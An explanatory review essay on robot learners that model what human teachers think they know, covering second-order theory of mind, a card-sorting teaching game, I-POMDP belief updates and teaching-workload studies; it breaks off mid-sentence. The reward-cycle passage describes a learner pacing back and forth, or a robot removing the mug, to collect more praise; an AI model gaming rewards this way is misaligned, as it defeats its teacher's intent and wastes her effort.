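# Robot learners that model what their human teachers think they know

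## Teachers, robot learners and what each believes about the other

A robot can learn a task from a person who writes no code. The person demonstrates the task, or marks which of two arrangements is better, and a learning program infers the rule or preferences behind these examples. In this literature, the person is called the teacher, and the learner is the robot or, quite often, on-screen software that stands in for one. The teacher knows the rule or preferences from the start. The learner assigns a probability to each candidate rule and updates these probabilities with every example. "The learner's belief" means this set of probabilities.

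In this kind of teaching, the teacher gives an example, the learner updates its belief and sends back feedback (a sentence, a gesture or a question), and the teacher uses that feedback to choose the next example. *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (2019) divides the teacher's work into keeping track of what the learner knows and choosing a demonstration that will inform a learner in that state. In its model, the teacher understands how the learner updates but doesn't know what the learner believed at the start or which features of the task it considers. Feedback reveals some of this. If the teacher misjudges what the learner knows, even a skilled choice of demonstration will be less useful, because it will suit a learner with different knowledge.

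### Three beliefs about one table

Mirenzi and Admoni (2026), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, describe a household robot that learns to set the table from several family members over a week. None of them is present for all the lessons. On Monday, one person teaches the robot where the utensils go, and on Thursday another corrects the position of the mug. Monday's teacher then returns and spends a lesson on the mug, although the robot has already learned that it goes behind the plate.

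At that moment, there are three beliefs to distinguish. The learner's belief puts a high probability on "mug behind the plate". The teacher's model of the learner is what Monday's teacher thinks the robot believes. She built it from the lessons she gave and the replies she got, so in her model the robot is still unsure where the mug is. The learner's model of the teacher's model is the robot's estimate of what she thinks it believes. The robot cannot observe her model, so it reconstructs it from the same starting point, using only the lessons and replies she took part in and leaving out Thursday.

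The robot can compare that estimate with its own belief. It is sure about the mug but estimates that the teacher thinks it is still unsure, so the difference is worth mentioning before she begins. Mirenzi and Admoni acknowledge that when the teacher is a simulation, the estimate matches her real model by construction. With a person, the estimate could be wrong, because the method assumes that she updates on her own lessons as the learner does and takes in every reply, while people forget things and get distracted.

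### Orders of theory of mind

Psychologists call reasoning about what someone else believes "theory of mind". Premack and Woodruff (1978) asked whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind, and said that an individual has one if he attributes mental states to himself and to others. They called it a theory because nobody can see mental states directly, and because a system of inferences about them can be used to predict what others will do.

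Premack and Woodruff tested Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. She watched thirty-second videotapes of a man in a cage trying to reach bananas, then chose between two photographs, one of which showed the solution. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. All three errors came on one problem, in which the man had to lift heavy cement blocks out of a box before he could move it. Premack and Woodruff took her choices as a sign that she understood what the man wanted, but they granted that the experiment alone could not rule out other explanations, such as her familiarity with similar scenes.

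They also left aside for later embedded inferences such as "Mary knows that John thinks he will win". They remarked that people become uncomfortable at about four steps of embedding. Two steps give second-order theory of mind, usually shortened to ToM-2. Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2025), in *Second-order Theory of Mind for Human Teachers and Robot Learners*, draw the idea partly from developmental psychology, where Astington, Pelletier and Homer (2002) studied how children's understanding of second-order false beliefs relates to their ability to reason about evidence. For example, Ann has a second-order false belief if she thinks Ben believes the biscuits are in the tin, but Ben saw someone move them.

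The orders carry over to the robot at the table:

- A ToM-0 (zeroth-order) learner has probabilities for where the mug goes, and no model of anybody's mind.
- A ToM-1 (first-order) learner also models what the teacher believes about where the mug goes.
- A ToM-2 learner models what the teacher believes about the learner's own belief.

In a teaching task, a first-order learner gains nothing by modeling the teacher's belief about the answer. The teacher knows the right answer, so the model only duplicates the learner's own probabilities. For this reason, *What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026) leaves a first-order learner out of its experiment and compares ToM-2 with ToM-0 directly.

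### Sorting cards by a hidden rule

Table-setting is a good illustration but an awkward laboratory task, and Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni use a card game instead. In the 2025 version, the robot has to identify a rule that the teacher has in mind for sorting cards into three piles, for instance reds in Pile 1, blues in Pile 2 and greens in Pile 3. Each round, the teacher plays one card according to the rule, say three red diamonds on Pile 1, and the robot responds with a remark about one feature of the rule. One card still leaves the robot unsure of the rule, since Pile 1 might be for reds or for diamonds, for example.

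The 2026 version has two bins. Cards differ in four classes of feature (color, fill, number and shape), and each class has three values. Each rule is based on one class. One value goes in bin 1, another goes in bin 2, and the third can go in either. For example, if red cards go in bin 1 and blue cards in bin 2, green cards can go in either. The learner replies after every card. The teacher decides when to stop, but the session resumes if the learner doesn't know the rule yet.

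The game has 24 possible rules, because there are four classes and each has six ways to assign two of three values to the bins. The rules are few enough to count by hand, which makes the game convenient for showing what an informative example is.

Researchers measure this as information gain, the amount, in bits, by which an example or an answer reduces the learner's uncertainty. An example that rules out half of the learner's belief gives 1 bit, and one that rules out three quarters gives 2, because it halves the belief twice. In general, the gain from such an example is −log₂ of the fraction that remains.

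Take a learner that starts with all 24 rules equally likely and strikes out only those that a placement breaks. The first card leaves 16 rules, whichever card it is, for a gain of 0.58 bits. Suppose that card was red and went into bin 1. The second card is where the teacher's skill begins to count:

| Second card | Rules left | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blue card in bin 2, same fill, number and shape as the first | 9 | 0.83 bits |
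| Blue card in bin 2, different in every feature | 12 | 0.42 bits |
| An identical red card in bin 1 | 16 | 0 bits |

The matched blue card is twice as useful as the mismatched one because it isolates the color. A teacher who sorts only red and blue cards can never finish teaching the rule, since three color rules fit everything the learner has seen: red and blue, red and green, and green and blue. The teacher has to put a green card in each bin to show which rule is correct. Four well-chosen cards are enough to teach any rule in this game, but three are not.

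Each of these values depends partly on what the learner already knows. The identical red card is worth nothing because the learner has already learned from the first one, but a teacher who thinks the learner missed the first has good reason to play it again.

The same arithmetic shows why it helps to have the teacher choose the examples. A learner that asks its own yes-or-no questions can average at most 1 bit per question, as Mirenzi and Admoni point out. A question that splits its belief evenly gives 1 bit whatever the answer. One that splits it into a quarter and three quarters gives 2 bits if the answer leaves the quarter and about 0.4 if it leaves the three quarters, which averages to 0.8. A teacher knows the right answer, and so can choose an example that rules out three quarters of the learner's belief and gives 2 bits. This advantage depends on the teacher knowing what the learner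 has yet to rule out.

### Teaching as mutual reasoning

Real teachers do not find the best card every time. The usual way to model them is as noisily rational: they choose better options more often than worse ones, and a parameter sets how much more often. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, use a rule of this kind in their account of how people teach by example:

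P_teacher(example | rule) ∝ P_learner(rule | example)^α

In words, the teacher favors examples that would leave the learner more confident of the right rule. Suppose one example would leave the learner 80% sure of it and another would leave it 40% sure. With α at 0 the teacher picks between them at random. With α at 1 the teacher picks the better one two times in three, with α at 2 four times in five, and as α grows without limit, always. (Some papers turn the dial the other way. In the 2025 proposal by Callaghan and colleagues the parameter β is a temperature, and a higher β means a less rational person.)

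The learner also reasons about the teacher. It assumes that a helpful person chose the example and infers which rule would have led that person to choose it. Each side's calculation therefore depends on the other's, and Shafto and colleagues solve the two equations by iterating until the values stop changing. They tested the model with a game in which a teacher marks points to show where a rectangle is. The model predicts that teachers will place points inside the rectangle at opposite corners. After a correction for area, the corners accounted for 87% of the points that people placed inside. People in the learner's role inferred that the points marked corners when they believed a teacher had chosen them, but not when they had chosen the points themselves.

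This is good evidence that people choose examples by thinking about what a learner will conclude, but weaker evidence about how they cope with an actual learner, because teachers in the rectangle game marked points for an imaginary pupil and got no reply. The equations also give teacher and learner the same prior beliefs, so the teacher's picture of the learner starts out correct by assumption.

*A Hierarchical Bayesian Model of Adaptive Teaching* (Chen, Palacci and colleagues, 2024) reports two online experiments with 312 adults. Teachers chose examples to fit what the learner already knew and adjusted them after feedback, and learners gave more feedback when the examples strayed from their background knowledge. So human teachers and learners both do some of this correcting without instruction from a roboticist.

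The standard equations are still incomplete. In *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had people teach short patterns of beads by making a sample necklace. Learners recovered the patterns better from necklaces made by human teachers than from ones the model generated. One likely reason is that the teachers expected learners to read a necklace from left to right, which the basic model does not account for. A robot that uses such a model to predict its teacher will have similar gaps in its predictions.

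### What the learner should say back

In most earlier work on robot learning, the learner chose whatever feedback it expected to give it the most information. Callaghan and colleagues argued in 2025 that choosing this way can mislead the teacher.

In the three-pile game, the most useful remark for the robot at one turn may still be the most useful at the next, so the robot repeats itself and seems to the teacher to have stopped learning. Or the robot comments on Pile 3 because it is uncertain about that pile, while the teacher is working on Pile 1, and the teacher concludes that the robot learned nothing from the last few cards. In both cases the robot may be closer to the rule than the teacher thinks, and the teacher goes back over material the robot has mastered. The teacher can also overestimate what the robot knows. "Reds belong in Pile 1" sounds certain even if the robot has yet to decide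 between reds and diamonds, and a teacher who believes the robot is certain may move on too soon.

They propose that the learner model what the teacher believes about it and choose its feedback accordingly. They expected the misunderstandings to come mainly from how the teacher interprets the robot's remarks and how the teacher thinks the robot interprets the cards. A teacher who doubts that the robot can make sense of the cards may ignore its replies and work through the deck in a fixed order. Feedback that shows the robot is a competent learner could lead such a teacher to start choosing cards again.

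A robot learns nothing by saying "I know the mug goes behind the plate." It benefits a turn later, if the teacher believes the remark and teaches something new. If the teacher was about to do so anyway, the interruption doesn't help. Whether such remarks are worthwhile depends on how often teachers are mistaken about what the robot knows and how well the robot can tell. The 2025 paper had no results on either question. It proposed experiments that would count the rounds a robot needed to learn the rule and the times a teacher wrongly believed that it had understood. They would also measure the mental effort of teaching with the NASA TLX, a standard workload questionnaire. One measure could improve without the others. A teacher could play better cards without playing fewer of them, or finish in fewer rounds but find the session more tiring.

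## How teachers and robots misjudge each other, and the work this adds

Monday's teacher misjudged what the robot knew when she thought it was still unsure about the mug. A teacher can also be wrong about how a robot learns, and that error tends to last longer. Anyone can correct her about the mug in one sentence, but if she mistakenly believes that the robot has to see a thing ten times before it learns it, she will underestimate what it knows after every lesson.

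Callaghan and colleagues give an example from their card game in which a teacher thinks the robot must see every red card in Pile 1 before it understands that reds go there. In the simpler two-bin game, this belief could lead a teacher to show many unnecessary cards. A deck with one card for each combination of color, fill, number and shape has 81 cards, and 27 of them are red. If the teacher puts all 27 in bin 1, the learner goes from 24 possible rules to four, all about color. Two of these assign red to bin 1, and two let red go in either bin. Three red cards that differ in fill, number and shape would leave the same four rules, because they put every fill, number and shape in bin 1. The other 24 red cards then have an information gain of zero. The teacher still has to show where blue and green cards go.

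### What people see when a robot learns

Researchers have mostly studied teachers' ideas about robot learning by looking at how people teach. This makes the ideas hard to isolate, because a teacher's feedback changes the robot's behavior, which changes what the teacher thinks. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by showing videos of learning robots to 34 people online. They asked the participants to imagine themselves as teachers, but the participants could not intervene.

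Both robots were simulated. One moved around a room of 64 squares, where it had to clean up two patches of dirt and find the exit without breaking any vases. The other was an arm that had to push a box of medication across a table to within a patient's reach. Both used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually favors the actions that lead to more reward. Participants saw an early, a middle and a late clip of each robot. After each clip, they wrote about the robot's goals, what it knew, how it made decisions and how it learned. They gave 816 answers in all.

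On average, people's estimates of how much of the task each robot had learned rose from clip to clip as the robots improved. They rated the cleaning robot as the faster learner early on and the arm as faster later, which matched the rewards the two robots collected.

Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Grounding Insight*, reread all 816 written answers and found three patterns of misreading. Observers often took exploration for a failure to learn ("It didn't learn anything"). They also overlooked gradual improvement or expected it to come faster. One thought the robot had gained knowledge and then lost it because it made an error on its third attempt. Finally, observers misread the robot's subgoals. For example, one thought avoiding furniture was so important to the robot that it got stuck whenever furniture was in the way. In each case, the observer assumed the robot's learning process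 was weaker than it was.

Much of what a reinforcement learner learns is invisible at first, and the arithmetic shows why. The cleaning robot keeps a value for each move it can make in each situation, and after each move it adjusts that value:

new value = old value + 0.1 × (reward + 0.95 × best value available next − old value)

This example uses the settings from a simulation in *Grounding Insight*, but ignores the dirt and starts every value at zero. The first time the robot reaches the exit, it gets a reward of 1, which raises the value of its last move to 0.1 and changes no other value. If it takes the same route again, the value of the second-to-last move rises to 0.0095. On a route of 14 moves, the exit reward doesn't affect the value of the first move until the fourteenth trip. Someone watching how the robot sets off could therefore see no improvement after thirteen successes.

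In the full simulation, the robot's largest internal updates came in its first 2,400 steps, before it began to collect rewards more often. (Hilpert and colleagues propose to show teachers these updates as a signal they call Insight.)

Some observers were right about what they saw, though, because a robot of this type does make some of its moves at random and probably reaches the exit for the first time by accident. The mistake is to conclude that it learned nothing from the accident. *Grounding Insight* calls the patterns frequent but gives no counts, so it is hard to say how common this mistake is. People can make such mistakes and still rate progress correctly on average, since their estimates of what the robot knows may rise over time but be too low at every point.

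### What makes a teacher step in

After each clip, the same survey asked participants how they would help the robot learn the task better. In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) analyzed these 204 answers and used them to build the TOSS framework, which stands for triggers, objectives, signals and strategies. A trigger is the behavior that makes a teacher want to intervene, and an objective is what the teacher hopes to change. A signal is the means, such as praise or a demonstration, and a strategy is the overall approach.

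Triggers depend on three judgments. The teacher decides whether the behavior is a pattern or a single event, measures it against either the task or the robot's own progress, and finds it welcome or unwelcome. Together these give eight types of trigger:

| What the teacher notices | Unwelcome | Welcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A pattern, measured against the task | The robot wanders until it happens upon dirt | It has mastered the whole task |
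| A single event, measured against the task | The arm strays off the table | The robot turns toward the dirt |
| A pattern, measured against the robot's progress | It goes back over squares it has already visited | Its route to the exit has improved |
| A single event, measured against the robot's progress | An unnecessary step breaks a vase | It has found the box and only has to go forward |

All of these are the teacher's judgments, so misreading the robot affects the decision to step in. Two people could watch the same clip of a robot exploring, and one might see aimless wandering while the other sees a decent attempt with some wasted moves. Hilpert and colleagues suggest that the first person would explain the goal or demonstrate the task, and the second would correct a detail. This is their interpretation of how the parts of the framework fit together, and they leave it to later work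 to test this with people teaching a live robot.

Some participants wanted to give the robot a map of the room or tell it where the vases were. The cleaning robot stored only values for its moves and couldn't store a map. Hilpert and colleagues take these answers as a sign that people assume a robot has a model of its surroundings and can absorb facts about them. If so, these participants misunderstood how this robot learns. But the question began with "If you could", and some participants were clearly redesigning the robot by adding new sensors or a hand that could grip. Those who asked for a map may also have known that the robot couldn't use one yet.

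Other participants would have left the robot alone, either to let it explore or because they thought it had finished learning. One wrote, "I think the robot has it all." A teacher who wrongly concludes this will stop teaching too early. The survey cannot show how often this happens, because none of the participants did any teaching.

### Robots that only seem to learn

Observers can also see learning where there is none. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, compare how often robots update what they know with how often they appear to. They use the word coupling for the link between teaching and learning, and their scale has four main levels:

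- With no coupling, the robot learns nothing from the interaction.
- With singular coupling, it updates once, usually after the session.
- With iterative coupling, it updates at intervals, for instance after each attempt.
- With step coupling, it updates continuously.

Hybrid systems combine levels. For example, a robot might adjust its grip from moment to moment but revise its task plan once a day.

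Dallas and colleagues rate each system twice, once for when the robot actually updates and once for when a teacher would think it does, based on its visible behavior. They selected 20 papers from the 195 references in a survey of the field. They present the result as a first trial of the scale and don't claim it is a complete review.

In several of these studies the robot did not learn, but its scripted movements, gaze and prompt responses made it look as though it did. Teachers exaggerated their actions, changed their timing and modified their demonstrations for a robot that would have done the same thing whatever they showed it. None of the 20 systems relied purely on continuous learning. The one that most looked as though it did was a robot in a 2014 experiment by Vollmer and colleagues, which did not learn but followed the teacher with its gaze.

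A robot that updates only after the session creates the opposite problem, because the teacher gets no sign of what each demonstration has achieved. Dallas and colleagues find that people in this position tend to repeat themselves or stick to safe examples. Teaching can improve if the robot merely appears to learn during the session. In a 2023 experiment by Hou and colleagues, one group taught a robot that moved to a new position between demonstrations, and another taught a robot that stayed put. Both robots learned only afterward, but people who taught the moving robot cared more about giving varied examples, and their robot performed better.

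A weakness of the second rating is that Dallas and colleagues inferred what teachers would perceive from how each system displayed its updates, which in most cases isn't the same as asking the teachers. Some of their conclusions also rest on only two or three systems, because the 20 papers are spread over so many levels. The finding about wasted effort is safer than the rest, because no adjustment by the teacher can improve a robot that doesn't learn.

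### When the robot misreads the teacher

A robot can also misunderstand its teacher, including what the teacher means by praise. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) distinguish between a reward as a payoff, which the learner tries to maximize, and a reward as a message that the last action was correct. Standard reinforcement learning treats rewards as payoffs.

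Ho and colleagues give the example of a dog called Fido, whose owner wants him to walk along a path into the house. She gives him a biscuit for each step in the right direction. Fido learns the route if he understands the biscuits as messages, but if he wants as many biscuits as he can get, he should keep stepping forward and back and never go in. They call this a positive reward cycle, a loop that brings the learner back to where it started with a net gain.

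A made-up example shows why the loop can earn more than going straight in. A step forward earns 0.5, a step back earns nothing, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9. If the house is four steps away, going straight in is worth 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73), or about 1.7. Pacing back and forth forever earns a biscuit on every other step and is worth 0.5 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + …), or about 2.6. The owner can break the loop by saving the biscuit for the doorway, or by punishing backward steps heavily enough to cancel the gain.

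A learner that treats feedback as a message makes a different calculation:

P(target behavior | feedback) ∝ P(feedback | target behavior) × P(target behavior)

The learner infers which behavior the teacher probably has in mind from what she rewarded and punished. It places no value on the rewards themselves, so it has no reason to seek more of them.

To find out which learner people have in mind, Ho and colleagues asked 39 people online to help train 24 cartoon dogs. Each dog made one move, and the participant responded on a scale that ran from a mild electric shock, through scolding and praise, to a few treats. The feedback from 36 of the 39 contained at least one positive reward cycle. A dog that walked up the path and came back through the forbidden garden earned an average net reward of 1.2, on a scale where praise counts as 0.5 and treats as 1.

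A follow-up with 80 new participants tested whether the scolding and praise on the scale had invited people to communicate. Half could only shock, tap, rub or give a biscuit, and the other half could only use words. Almost the same number produced cycles in each group, 36 of 40 with the physical scale and 35 of 40 with the verbal one.

Participants used feedback in different ways. In the first experiment, 15 people rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, as the communication account predicts. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even one that led away from the house, which neither account had predicted. Each dog also moved only once, so participants could not see a dog going in circles and correct it. Ho and colleagues made this possible in later experiments, with a single dog that improved over time and with programs that learned from the feedback, and they report the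 same strong bias toward communication.

A robot that treats praise as a payoff therefore starts with the wrong model of most teachers. Suppose the robot at the table earns praise for putting the mug behind the plate, then takes the mug away so it can put it back and be praised again. The teacher meant the praise as a message, so she is likely to think the robot is broken or hasn't understood. She then has to work out that her praise is causing the behavior.

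The robot can also be wrong about what the teacher thinks it knows, a possibility that Callaghan and colleagues raise too. Suppose Monday's teacher hears over dinner that someone else has cleared up the robot's uncertainty about the mug. The robot doesn't know she heard this, so it still estimates that she thinks it is unsure, and it begins the next lesson by telling her something she already knows. One remark like this does little harm. It would be worse if the robot made the opposite mistake and kept quiet because it wrongly assumed that she was up to date.

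### How researchers measure the burden

The teaching burden is what teaching costs a person in steps, time and mental load, and each of these needs its own measure.

To measure mental load, most researchers use the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Hart and Staveland published in 1988. It covers six factors: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), for example, people who had steered groups of robots rated each factor on a 21-point scale, and the overall score was the average of the six ratings.

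Few studies of robot teaching use the questionnaire in exactly the same way. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026), which compares teaching by hand, by joystick and by gesture, uses seven-point scales and leaves out temporal demand. Because a high performance rating means satisfaction rather than load, the study subtracts it from 8 before averaging, so a 6 counts as a load of 2. The same score may therefore mean different things in different experiments, and it is safer to compare conditions within a study.

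An average workload score can hide a trade-off between its parts. In *DexDirect* (2026), people who demonstrated tasks by moving a robot arm with their own hands reported an overall load of 2.01, against 3.08 and 3.81 for two other systems. Compared with the system that scored 3.08, mental demand fell from 3.19 to 1.77 and frustration from 2.79 to 1.47, but demonstrating took some more physical effort. This is a real reduction in the workload of people who teach robots, but it came from better controls and doesn't show whether they knew what the robot had learned.

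A teacher's extra steps are easy to count. In the two-bin card game, a learner that starts with no knowledge needs four well-chosen cards, so a teacher who plays nine has played five too many. Two of the four are needed to show that the third value can go in either bin. Another measure is the number of cards that gave the learner no new information. Deliberation time, the pause between the robot's reply and the teacher's next card, is harder to interpret. A long pause may mean that the reply confused the teacher or gave them something worth thinking about.

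Low counts can also mislead. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026), a study of robots that ask people for help, warns that a short time or a small number of actions may reflect early failure. Similarly, a teacher who stops before the robot has learned the task will have used few examples and little time, so these numbers are informative only alongside a test of what the robot learned.

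Of the recent workload studies, *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring the work of keeping track of what a robot knows. Eighteen people wearing smart glasses put away household objects in a mock home and taught a robot who owned the objects, what they were for and where they belonged. In one round, participants decided what to tell the robot. In the other two, the robot asked them questions, either while they were tidying or after they had finished. A program chose the questions by comparing what the robot might need to know with what it had already stored.

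Besides the six NASA-TLX scales, participants answered questions about particular burdens. Three of these were about monitoring gaps: continually judging what the robot still lacked, worrying about omissions, and having to volunteer or confirm information. The scores below are out of 7, and higher scores mean more burden.

| Measure | Person decides what to teach | Robot asks afterward | Robot asks during the task |
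| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall NASA-TLX | 3.13 | 3.01 | 3.09 |
| Monitoring gaps | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
| Having to recall the situation | 3.94 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
| Interruption | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |

The robot's questions cut the work of monitoring by about two points, but overall workload hardly changed (p = .546), probably because each way of teaching had its own difficulties. People who answered afterward had to remember what they had done with each object, and people who answered during the task were interrupted, although the evidence for the interruption is weak. Hu and colleagues do not conclude that total effort was equal, and with 18 participants they could easily have missed a modest difference.

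The interviews show more clearly what monitoring involves. One participant who had to choose what to teach didn't know "what kind of knowledge it needs". Another, after answering all the robot's questions, still couldn't tell who was responsible for anything it hadn't asked about. Eleven of the 18 participants ranked questions during the task as their first choice, while two preferred to decide for themselves what to teach.

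### From misunderstanding to extra work

Callaghan and colleagues propose that unhelpful feedback from the robot creates or sustains a teacher's mistaken beliefs, and that acting on those beliefs makes teaching take more effort than it needs to. The evidence for each step varies with the mistake.

A teacher who underestimates what the robot knows repeats material it has already learned. The best evidence for this comes from a 2024 experiment by Hou and colleagues, included in Dallas and colleagues' review. People who gave all their demonstrations before the robot learned anything repeated themselves more, took longer and reported a higher mental workload than people whose robot learned along the way and asked for demonstrations. Because the robot that learned along the way also chose what to ask for, as in *EgoAsk*, the experiment cannot separate the benefit of knowing what the robot has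 learned from the benefit of having the robot choose the next example.

A teacher who overestimates what the robot has learned stops too early. This adds work later, when the robot makes a mistake and someone has to find the gap and resume teaching. People in the TOSS survey said they would stop once the robot seemed to have mastered the task. How often they would be wrong, and how much work it would take to start again, are open questions.

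Odd feedback takes effort to interpret. If the robot comments on a different pile from the one the teacher is working on, she has to decide whether it is confused, it is ahead of her, or she made a mistake. This is the most direct way a misunderstanding can add mental load, but in 2025 Callaghan and colleagues only argued for it. One participant in *EgoAsk* described something similar. The robot acknowledged his answers by saying it had remembered them, and he complained that he had no idea what it had remembered.

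Callaghan and colleagues cite Koppol's 2023 doctoral thesis, *Interactive Machine Learning from Humans*, for cases in which teachers ignored the learner's feedback altogether and played their cards in a systematic order. This could increase or reduce the teacher's burden, because working through a deck in order takes more cards but very little thought per card.

Reward cycles also add work for the teacher, who has to change how she gives praise when she sees one. Ho and colleagues measured the feedback that produces the cycles. The effort of finding and removing them would have to be measured separately, for example with the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire.

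There is good evidence that people misread robots and that robots can misread praise, and some evidence that teaching is easier when the robot takes over finding the gaps in its knowledge. The claim that these misreadings add to the teacher's work rests mostly on argument. To test it, an experimenter would have to keep the robot's learning the same, vary only the accuracy of the teacher's model of the robot, and measure the number of examples and the teacher's mental load separately.

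## How a learner represents what its teacher thinks it knows

To correct its teacher's beliefs about what it knows, a robot must keep a record of those beliefs separate from its actual knowledge. Callaghan and colleagues model both in an interactive partially observable Markov decision process (I-POMDP). Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005) devised the I-POMDP in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* for agents that must take one another into account when planning. It extends the POMDP, the standard model of a single agent acting with incomplete information about its situation.

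### One agent and a hidden rule

A POMDP has six parts. For the robot in the card game, they are:

- The states are the possible sorting rules. One of them is true, and the robot cannot see which.
- The actions are the remarks the robot can make.
- The transition function, T, gives the probability that one state changes into another. The rule stays the same throughout a session, so here T gives "no change" a probability of 1.
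- The observations are the cards the teacher plays and the bins she puts them in.
- The observation function, Ω, gives the probability of each observation in each state. If the rule sends red to bin 1 and blue to bin 2, a red card in bin 2 has a probability of zero.
- The reward function, R, scores the robot's actions, for instance by how much the robot learns afterward.

(Callaghan and colleagues use these letters. In the 2005 paper, Ω is the set of observations and O is the function.)

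The robot updates its belief in two steps, which the same two researchers describe in a later paper. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, call the steps prediction and correction. The robot predicts how the state may have changed, then corrects the prediction using what it observed:

new belief in s′ ∝ Ω(observation | s′) × Σ T(s′, s) × old belief in s

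The sum runs over every state s that might have been true a moment earlier, and ∝ means that the results must be rescaled to add up to 1. Because the rule never changes, the sum equals the old belief in that rule. The robot multiplies it by how well the rule fits the card. With 24 equally likely rules, the first card has a likelihood of zero under eight of them, and the probability of each of the other 16 rises from 1/24 to 1/16. The robot then doesn't need to store the card, because its new belief contains all the card's information about the rule.

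Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz point out that a POMDP can include other people only if the agent can treat their behavior as part of the environment, for example as noise. A ToM-0 learner treats its teacher this way, updating its belief about the rule as cards arrive.

### Adding the teacher to the state

In an I-POMDP, a state includes a model of the other agent as well as a description of the world. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi call this an interactive state. For the card-sorting robot, one interactive state might be that the rule is "red in bin 1, blue in bin 2" and that the teacher thinks the robot is 60% sure of it. Another might be that the rule is the same but the teacher thinks the robot has no idea what it is.

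Callaghan and colleagues write the whole model as ⟨IS_L, A, T, O, R, Ω⟩, where L is the level of theory of mind and O is the set of observations. The only new part is IS_L, the set of interactive states. Each one pairs a state with a model of the other agent, and that model is itself an I-POMDP one level lower. A second-order learner therefore has three levels:

| Level | Whose view it is | What it contains |
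| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | The learner's | Each possible rule, paired with a possible teacher |
| 1 | The teacher's, as the learner imagines it | The rule she is teaching, paired with a possible learner |
| 0 | The learner's, as it imagines the teacher imagining it | A probability for each rule, and no model of anybody |

The learner calculates its actual belief from level 2 by adding up the probabilities of all the pairs that share a rule. This gives a probability for each of the 24 rules, which the learner can compare with the probabilities in level 0. Where the two differ, the learner thinks the teacher is wrong about what the learner believes.

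Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz distinguish intentional models of other agents, which include beliefs, preferences and rationality, from subintentional models, which do not, such as a machine that follows a fixed program. A second-order learner needs an intentional model of its teacher because it is trying to learn what she believes.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi also assume that no agent can directly observe or alter another's model. In the card game, the teacher's model of the robot therefore changes only through the cards she plays and the remarks she hears.

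### Updating two beliefs with one card

When the teacher plays a card, the learner has to revise its belief about the rule and its estimate of what she now thinks it knows. Callaghan and colleagues do both in one equation. Here it is with each interactive state written as a pair, (s, m), for the rule and the model of the teacher, and with a prime marking the new round:

b(s′, m′) ∝ Ω(o | s′, m′) × Σ b(s, m) × T(s′, s) × P(b_H′ | b_H, a_H)

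- b(s, m) is the probability the learner gave to a pair before the card, and b(s′, m′) is the probability it gives to a pair afterward. The sum runs over all the earlier pairs.
- T(s′, s) is the transition function from the POMDP. It removes any pair in which the rule has changed.
- P(b_H′ | b_H, a_H) is the probability that the teacher's belief moves from b_H to b_H′ after she plays card a_H. Her belief includes her model of the learner. To calculate this term, the learner works out how she would expect it to react to the card.
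- Ω(o | s′, m′) is the probability of what the learner saw, o, if the rule is s′ and the teacher is as m′ describes. A placement that breaks the rule gets zero.

The card appears twice in the equation, as the teacher's action (a_H) and as the learner's observation (o). It gives the learner evidence about the rule and also changes what the teacher thinks the learner knows.

In the full version from 2005, the agent also averages over everything the other agent might have done and observed. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate the need for this with a game in which two agents face two doors, and a tiger is behind one of them. Each agent listens for a growl, hears it from the correct side 85% of the time, and does not know what the other heard. Suppose both start undecided and the first agent hears a growl on the left. Its belief that the tiger is on the left rises to 0.85. There is a 74.5% chance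 that the other agent heard the same thing (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) and is now also at 0.85, and a 25.5% chance that it heard a growl on the right and is at 0.15. The first agent has to keep track of both possibilities, and the number of possibilities grows with every growl.

Much of this averaging is unnecessary in the card game, because the learner sees every card the teacher plays and knows every remark she has heard. But it cannot see how she interprets them.

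### Why a first-order learner gains nothing

A first-order learner would pair each rule with a model of what the teacher believes about the rule. Suppose only two rules are possible, "red goes in bin 1" and "diamonds go in bin 1". Either rule could be true and the teacher could believe either, which gives four pairs. But the teacher chose the rule, so the two pairs in which she is wrong have a probability of zero. In the other two, the rule is red and she believes it is red, or the rule is diamonds and she believes it is diamonds. If the learner thinks red is 70% likely, it gives the first of these pairs a probability of 0.7 and the second 0.3. Each card changes the probabilities of the rule and of the teacher's belief together, so the learner never knows anything about her that it could not work out from its own belief. This depends on the teacher being certain of the rule. In the tiger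 game, a first-order model is useful because neither agent knows where the tiger is. It would also be useful to the table-setting robot if family members disagreed about where the mug goes, since the robot would then have to track who believes what.

The learner in Shafto and colleagues' model of teaching also goes beyond first order, since it considers how the teacher expected her example to change its belief. But the model can't represent a teacher who starts out wrong about what the learner knows.

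### A worked example with two rules

A simplified game with made-up numbers shows how a teacher's estimate of the learner's beliefs can gradually diverge from what the learner actually believes. The rule is that either red cards or diamonds go in bin 1, and all other cards go in bin 2. The learner starts by assigning a probability of 0.5 to each possibility. The true rule is that red cards go in bin 1.

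The teacher puts a red diamond in bin 1. The card fits both rules equally well, so the learner stays at 0.5. But the teacher has color on her mind, and to her the card is obviously about red. She supposes that the learner sees it the same way and gives the card a likelihood of 0.9 under the red rule and 0.3 under the diamond rule. In her model, the learner's belief in the red rule is now:

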